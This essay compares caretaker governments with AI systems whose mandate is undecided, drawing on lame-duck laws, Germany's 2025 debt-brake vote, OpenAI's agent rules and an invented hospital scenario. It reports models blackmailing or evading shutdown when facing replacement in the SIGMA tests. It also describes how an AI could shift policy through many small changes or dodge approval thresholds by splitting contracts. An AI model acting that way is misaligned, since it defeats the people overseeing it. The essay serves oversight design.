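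Defenders of both legislatures could point out that voters had just returned Republican majorities to them. In Wisconsin the same legislators could have passed the same bills in January, but Evers would have vetoed them. In North Carolina the new house would have been one Republican vote short of overriding a veto. The bills therefore depended on the part of the old government that the election had removed. This makes them much clearer abuses than most midnight rules, which an agency might have finished anyway. Reversal is also a poor protection here, because Evers could not repeal the laws without the legislators who had passed them.

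### The old Bundestag's last vote

The Christian Democrats won Germany's election on 23 February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing. Their leader, Friedrich Merz, then agreed with the Social Democrats to exempt most defence spending from the limit and to create a €500 billion fund for infrastructure. This meant changing the constitution, which takes a two-thirds vote in the Bundestag, the lower house. Merz argued that Germany had to rearm quickly because it could no longer count on American protection.

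With the Greens, these parties had a two-thirds majority in the old Bundestag, but their 413 seats in the new one were seven too few. Under the constitution, the old Bundestag's term lasts until the new one first meets, which was due on 25 March. The old members passed the amendment on 18 March, and the upper house, which represents the states, approved it three days later.

Members of the far-right AfD and of the Left party asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the old Bundestag from meeting. The court refused, holding that the old Bundestag kept its full powers until its successor convened. The court also refused to halt the vote over claims that members had too little time to study the proposals.

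This case resembles North Carolina's, since the majority acted before the election results could deprive it of the votes it needed. Urgency is a weak defence, because the new Bundestag would sit within a week. But the amendment gave the next government more choices, since it permitted borrowing without requiring it, and the incoming chancellor had asked for the change. The parties that lost influence had together won over a third of the new seats, enough to block or bargain over any amendment. The Left had long wanted to relax the debt brake but objected to an exemption for weapons, so Merz might have had to negotiate different terms with it. A later Bundestag that wants to restore the old limit will also need a two-thirds majority, and it will still have to repay whatever its predecessors borrowed.

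### Whether a mandate lasts until the final day

The best argument for full power is that voters elect a government for a fixed term. On this view, Americans chose Biden in 2020 to govern until 20 January 2025, and in 2024 they chose who would govern after that. Someone also has to be able to act in the meantime. Jimmy Carter had already lost to Reagan when he completed an agreement with Iran on 19 January 1981. The agreement freed 52 American hostages and committed the United States to release Iranian assets, and few people would have wanted Carter to leave it to Reagan.

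A fixed date is also harder to manipulate than an informal duty to hold back. In 2016 Senate Republicans refused for most of a year to consider Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court, on the grounds that voters were about to choose a new president. In 2020 they confirmed Trump's nominee eight days before an election. They gave reasons for treating the two cases differently, but if one side can define the duty of restraint each time, the duty mostly benefits the majority.

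Critics reply that an election is newer evidence of what voters want, and that a defeated official no longer has to face them. These arguments are persuasive for an official like Walker, whom voters had just rejected, but less so for a president leaving because of a term limit or for legislators whom voters have re-elected.

The fixed-term argument is convincing about who should act before the handover, but it doesn't show that their decisions should be hard to change afterwards. Laws passed mid-term also outlast the term, but they are passed before voters have chosen the next government or legislature. An outgoing government could therefore keep its full power to deal with emergencies and finish ordinary work. Any other major measure adopted after the election would lapse some months into the next term unless the new government or legislature confirmed it. Under this rule, Wisconsin's laws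 would have needed Evers's signature to stay in force, and Merz would have needed seven more votes in the new Bundestag.

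## Applying caretaker rules to an AI whose mandate is undecided

Writers on AI seem rarely to compare an AI system whose mandate is undecided with a caretaker government. The nearest parallel from public law is probably administrative law, which governs how legislatures hand power to agencies. Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law offers lessons for deciding what to delegate to AI systems. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislators who create them and the judges who oversee them, and they may drift from their original goals. AI systems raise both problems. But administrative law mostly assumes that a legislature has already delegated a power, whereas caretaker rules apply when the authority to decide has lapsed or is still unsettled.

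### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI added rules for agents (models that take actions in the world) in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on later updates, the most recent from August 2026, mention no change to those rules.

The first rule is that a model and its user should share an understanding of the model's "scope of autonomy" before it starts a long task. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, then waits for the user to agree.

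After that, the model must stay within the scope, even if going beyond it seems to benefit the user. It can ask for a wider scope but cannot assume one. Every scope must include a shutdown timer, and when the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model always needs explicit authorisation to deceive, acquire resources or modify itself. The same limits apply to any AI systems it passes work to.

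The second rule is that the model should minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer steps it can easily undo itself. If a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. Before a step that would otherwise be irreversible, it might back up the data and do a trial run. Afterward, it might record what it did and how to reverse it.

OpenAI's rules come close to New Zealand's first two steps, since asking first defers a decision and archiving an email is a holding arrangement. They are stricter in an emergency, because they allow no exception to the agreed scope, whereas a caretaker minister can make almost any urgent decision after consulting other parties. This works well if the user can reply within a minute, but badly if nobody is available.

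OpenAI also tells its models to do nothing when two of its most basic rules conflict. The human cases give some reason to doubt that doing nothing is always safe. In South Korea, an acting president's refusal to appoint judges blocked a decision that the National Assembly had already made.

A larger gap concerns who has the right to give instructions. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of developers, who build products on its models, and developers' instructions above users'. If two instructions from the same level conflict, the later one wins. This makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but if two people claim the same position, whoever wrote last would prevail. OpenAI does tell models to seek confirmation before a step that could have serious consequences if the origin of an instruction is unclear, but in a dispute each claimant would confirm their own instruction.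 How the rules would apply to such a dispute is an inference from their general wording, which seems to assume that everyone knows who the user is.

### What training on such a document changed

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so it matters whether training on such a document works. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model train itself on one. Their document was adapted partly from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and had three chapters, on being safe, ethical and helpful.

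The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, first wrote its own exercises. Each was a pair of dilemmas that differed in only one fact, such as whether someone had authorised the action, so that the right response to one was wrong for the other. The model also wrote the marking criteria, checked its work against the document, and rejected exercises it found too easy. This produced 7,137 pairs.

The researchers then trained the model in two ways. In one version, it answered each question 16 times with the document in view, graded the answers itself, and learned from the best one. In the other, reinforcement learning, it received a higher reward for answers it graded highly. The training used only single written questions, while most of the tests put the model in simulated jobs where it could use tools over many steps.

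| Test | Original model | Trained on best answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful requests (score, lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Carrying out similar harmless requests (score, higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Pursuing goals such as evading shutdown | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |

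The third test comes closest to a lame-duck period, because the model plays an agent about to lose its job. In the blackmail scenario, the original model misbehaved 92.3% of the time, and the model trained on its best answers did so 9.0% of the time. These are large improvements, but a hospital or ministry could not accept an official who blackmailed colleagues in 9% of handovers.

When Zhang and colleagues left the chapter on helpfulness out of the document, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8. Australian officials similarly applied a rule against political appointments so broadly that it blocked ordinary ones. A document that covers only restraint seems likely to produce an AI that neglects routine administration.

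The improvement depended heavily on the model reasoning before it answered. When reasoning was switched off, unethical acts in the replacement test rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. This could matter for a system that makes thousands of quick decisions a day, because its operator may switch off reasoning to save time and money.

The same model wrote the exercises, graded the answers and learned from them. Zhang and colleagues warn that this amplifies the model's own interpretation of the document and any flaws in the document itself. They also note that models may recognise when someone is testing them. None of the tests covers two people with equal claims who give opposite orders. The results therefore show that training can make a model more restrained in general, but not how it would act under a disputed mandate.

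### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed something much closer to an AI caretaker government. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he worried about the Singularity, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as each generation of AI designs a more capable one. He thought nobody could stop the technology and nobody yet knew how to make the outcome good, so he suggested building a system somewhat more intelligent than people to keep the world safe while they worked on the problem. The "AI Nanny" would control a huge number of robots and have access to worldwide surveillance.

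Its built-in goals would include:

- a strong inhibition against changing those goals or quickly increasing its own intelligence
- handing control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
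- staying open to suggestions that it has misunderstood its goals

Some of these resemble caretaker rules. The limit on changing itself stops a temporary ruler from making itself stronger. The condition about public opposition is a little like New Zealand's requirement to establish majority support, except that the Nanny would estimate the majority's view without asking. But abolishing disease, death and scarcity would go far beyond routine administration, and would transform society more than any elected government has.

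The handover is the weakest part of the plan. The Nanny would give power to another AI, which does not yet exist, and Goertzel does not explain who would decide whether this successor was fit to rule. If people had not solved the problem after 200 years, he suggests relaunching the Nanny for a couple of hundred more. If they solved it after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thinks would be bearable because life under the Nanny would be pleasant. In the abstract of his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also mentions a version that would prevent the Singularity for ever, which would make the Nanny a permanent government.

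Goertzel answers many objections himself, including the worry that power corrupts. He replies that this is a fact about human psychology and need not apply to a machine with fixed goals. The original model in the SIGMA experiments gives some reason for doubt, since it pursued goals such as evading shutdown in more than half the test scenarios. But Goertzel had in mind a system with explicitly programmed goals, which works differently from today's language models. He concedes that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of listening to people who tell it that it has done so. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw after the launch.

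The philosopher David Chalmers objects in *The Singularity* that a Nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, ordinary AI would probably be a level ahead and the Nanny would be obsolete. An enormous joint project might avoid this, but a single breakaway group could still defeat the project. Chalmers still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

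According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems involved in making a permanently friendly superintelligence. This seems the most damaging objection. People can accept a caretaker they do not fully trust because it does so little, but a caretaker that controls the world's robots needs as much trust as a permanent ruler, even if its term is short.

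### A hospital network with two boards

The rules are easier to apply to a system with narrower powers. The following example and its figures are invented, and the answers are inferences from the human cases.

Suppose an AI system runs purchasing, staffing and bed allocation for a network of four hospitals. The board installed it but has not yet decided what it can do without approval. Then the association that owns the hospitals elects a new board, and the old board disputes the vote count. A court will rule in ten weeks. Both boards are sending the system instructions, and the new board has promised to replace it with a rival product.

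Under New Zealand's sequence, the system would defer a decision if possible, make a temporary arrangement if not, and consult both boards if neither option works.

**Reordering drugs** is routine administration when it continues an existing policy, so the system should keep buying the usual month's supply of insulin from the usual wholesaler. Buying two years' supply to get a discount is not routine, because it commits the next board's money. Nor is switching to a brand that doctors have not approved, because that changes how they treat patients.

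**Renewing a supplier** needs a holding arrangement. A contract for dialysis supplies, worth £2 million a year, runs out in week four, and patients will need supplies before the court rules. The supplier offers either a five-year renewal at the current price or a three-month extension at 6% more. The extension costs an extra £30,000 and lasts until about seven weeks after the ruling, while the renewal would commit the next board to £10 million. The system should take the extension. If the supplier offered only the renewal, the system should consult both boards and ask for a right to cancel that the next board could afford to use. Victoria's motorway contract lacked such a right.

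**Filling a senior post** can usually wait if a deputy steps in. If the director of patient safety resigns, the deputy could act as director until two months after the ruling, and the next board could then appoint a permanent director. The system should not choose the acting director, because whoever holds this post investigates errors, including the system's own. A rule that the deputy takes over automatically, as first assistants do in the United States, would keep the system from making that choice.

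**Closing a ward** is harder, because the old board had decided before the dispute that a half-empty children's ward would close in week six. New Zealand's ministers could probably carry out such a decision, though official advice suggests consulting other parties first if it would be hard to reverse. The system should ask both boards, close the ward if both still want that, and keep it open if they disagree. Keeping it open would cost £40,000 a week, or £160,000 until the ruling, but the next board could still close it. If the ward closed now and the nurses left, reopening it might take a year. If there were too few nurses to run it safely, doctors could move the children to another of the network's hospitals for a few weeks while the network kept the ward's equipment and remaining staff.

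**Answering an outbreak** cannot wait for either board. If a drug-resistant infection is spreading, the system should help the infection-control doctors carry out the hospitals' existing emergency plan by finding isolation rooms, restricting visits and postponing non-urgent operations. It should give both boards the same information at the same time. Each measure should end after a week unless the doctors renew it, because patients whose operations are postponed may get worse. The emergency doesn't justify signing a contract for a permanent isolation unit.

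**Changing the triage rule**, which sets the order in which emergency patients see a doctor, could do harm that the next board could not undo, even though anyone with access could restore the old software settings in a minute. For example, the system might calculate that a new rule would cut the average wait by 8% but make patients over 80 wait longer, and some of them could be harmed before the old rule was restored. Who should wait longest is also partly a question of values, which the system has no mandate to settle. It should defer the change and give its calculations to the next board. If it finds that the current rule is dangerous, perhaps because a sensor gives false readings for some patients, it can ask nurses to check those patients by hand until someone with authority changes the rule.

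The sequence does not cover cases where the two boards give opposite answers and the matter cannot wait. The system should not decide which board has the better legal claim, because the court is deciding that. The system also has an apparent conflict of interest, since one board wants to keep it and the other wants to replace it. The boards could name a person in advance to break such ties, or their lawyers could ask the court for a temporary order.

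### A breach without a political price

The comparison with caretaker governments has several weak points. The first is that a minister who breaks the caretaker convention risks bad publicity and perhaps votes, while an AI system does not stand for election. Training may make breaches less likely, as the SIGMA results suggest, but it does not help whoever has to deal with the consequences of one.

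American law treats certain acts by an unlawfully serving acting official as void. The same remedy could protect the next board even if it did nothing to deter the system. But if the system signed the five-year dialysis contract anyway, cancelling it would be unfair to a supplier who could not have known that the system lacked the authority. The hospitals would therefore have to publish the limits on the system's authority and send them to suppliers.

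Voiding a decision also requires a record of it and of the authority behind it. This record should be easier to get from software than from ministers, provided the system cannot alter it. Someone must also have a reason to challenge the decision. In the United States, the challenger is usually someone the decision harmed, but a patient who waited longer because of a staffing change may never find out why.

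Even then, nobody can void a missed operation. Any deterrent to decisions like that has to apply to people. The company that supplies the system, or the managers who gave it too much access, could be liable for the harm, which would give them a reason to build in limits before a dispute begins.

### No successor and no end date

A caretaker government normally leaves when its successor takes office, but an AI system might have no successor. If nobody decides its mandate, it could continue for years under arrangements that everyone regards as provisional.

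Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) addresses part of this problem in a theory of AI assistants. It defines a mandate as an authorisation to act for someone, which that person can revoke. If nobody holds a mandate over a system, responsibility for it falls to its owner, who must always be able to shut it down. This rule usually identifies someone to consult, but it would not settle the hospital case, because the two boards are arguing about who speaks for the owner.

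An expiry date would stop the arrangement from continuing by default, and OpenAI's shutdown timer is a version of this. It works only if someone other than the system controls renewal and somebody is ready to take over the work. Election deadlines in Bangladesh and Pakistan did little to limit caretakers because each country still needed a government after the deadline passed. Similarly, if the hospitals had no staff who could order drugs without the system, nobody would dare to let its authority expire.

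The system's powers could instead shrink in stages. After ten weeks it might lose the power to extend contracts, and after fifteen it might be limited to reordering drugs and helping to carry out emergency plans. Staff would take over everything else, so the hospitals would have to keep enough trained people and let them practise.

The opposite happened in Belgium, where the limits on caretakers loosened over time. Belgium's newly elected parliament could approve a budget and question the ministers who spent it. No equivalent body supervises the hospital system, so a longer wait gives it no stronger claim to decide. Shrinking its powers would also put some pressure on the people responsible for settling its remit.

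### Routine choices that add up to a policy

OpenAI expects agents to fill in details that users leave out (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). An agent that fills in enough of them can set policy without making any single decision that looks important.

For example, the hospital system might cut the smallest hospital's nursing hours by 2% each week and move them to the largest, where demand is higher. Each week's change would look like ordinary rostering. After ten weeks, the small hospital would have lost about 18% of its nursing hours, and the next board might find it already on the way to closure. Ministers can also change policy in small steps, but they work much more slowly. Pakistan's caretakers took about ten weeks to make 442 personnel decisions, and software could make as many in minutes.

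A list of reserved subjects, like the one the Dutch parliament draws up, would not prevent this on its own. If the list reserved "closing a hospital" for the board, the system could still move the nurses. The list would also need limits on the total change since the dispute began. If no hospital could lose more than 5% of its nursing hours, the system would have to stop and ask in the third week.

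Someone has to choose those limits in advance and will probably miss some that matter, so people also need to review the overall pattern of decisions. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for companies, in which people write the policies that limit agents, review the agents' actions, and make the decisions that commit the company. Nobody has yet measured how well this division works.

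The best time to write the list is before any dispute, when the board still has a clear mandate. If the board didn't write one then, the two rival boards may still be able to agree on one. Neither knows whether it will win, so each has a reason to keep the system from doing anything that would limit the winner's choices.

### A system that judges its own limits

Muldoon judged for himself whether the currency crisis was urgent. An AI system would make judgements like this constantly. In the hospital example, it decides that a drug order is routine, that a contract cannot wait and that an infection counts as an outbreak. If it gets these wrong, it can exceed its authority even while following the sequence perfectly.

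A court cannot review thousands of decisions a day. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a faster outside check for important actions. The system declares what it intends to do, and independent parties use digital signatures tied to that action to confirm that the necessary conditions exist. Separate software then applies fixed rules to decide whether the action can go ahead, however persuasive the system's own reasoning is. Before the hospital system moved the children to another hospital, for instance, a nurse manager might have to confirm the staff shortage and a doctor that the move was safe.

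The people who sign need their own sources of information. If the nurse manager reads the staffing figures from a screen that the system controls, her signature adds very little. Israel's Supreme Court faced a similar problem with the maritime agreement, because the judges relied on secret reports from the government's own security agencies. The nurse manager is better placed than the judges were because she can go to the ward and count the staff herself.

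The number of requests also has to stay manageable. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. A doctor on a night shift can think about each of three requests but will probably approve three hundred without thinking.

Someone must decide which actions need a signature, and *Governing Actions, Not Agents* leaves this as an open question of judgement and accountability. If the system sorts the actions itself, it is again judging its own limits, just earlier in the process. It seems safer to have separate software apply simple rules, such as requiring a signature for any contract over £50,000, any permanent appointment and any change to the triage settings. These rules will sometimes delay a harmless purchase or miss a harmful one, and a system could stay under the threshold by splitting a large contract into small ones. A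 person with access to the original records should therefore check a random sample of the decisions that went through without a signature.
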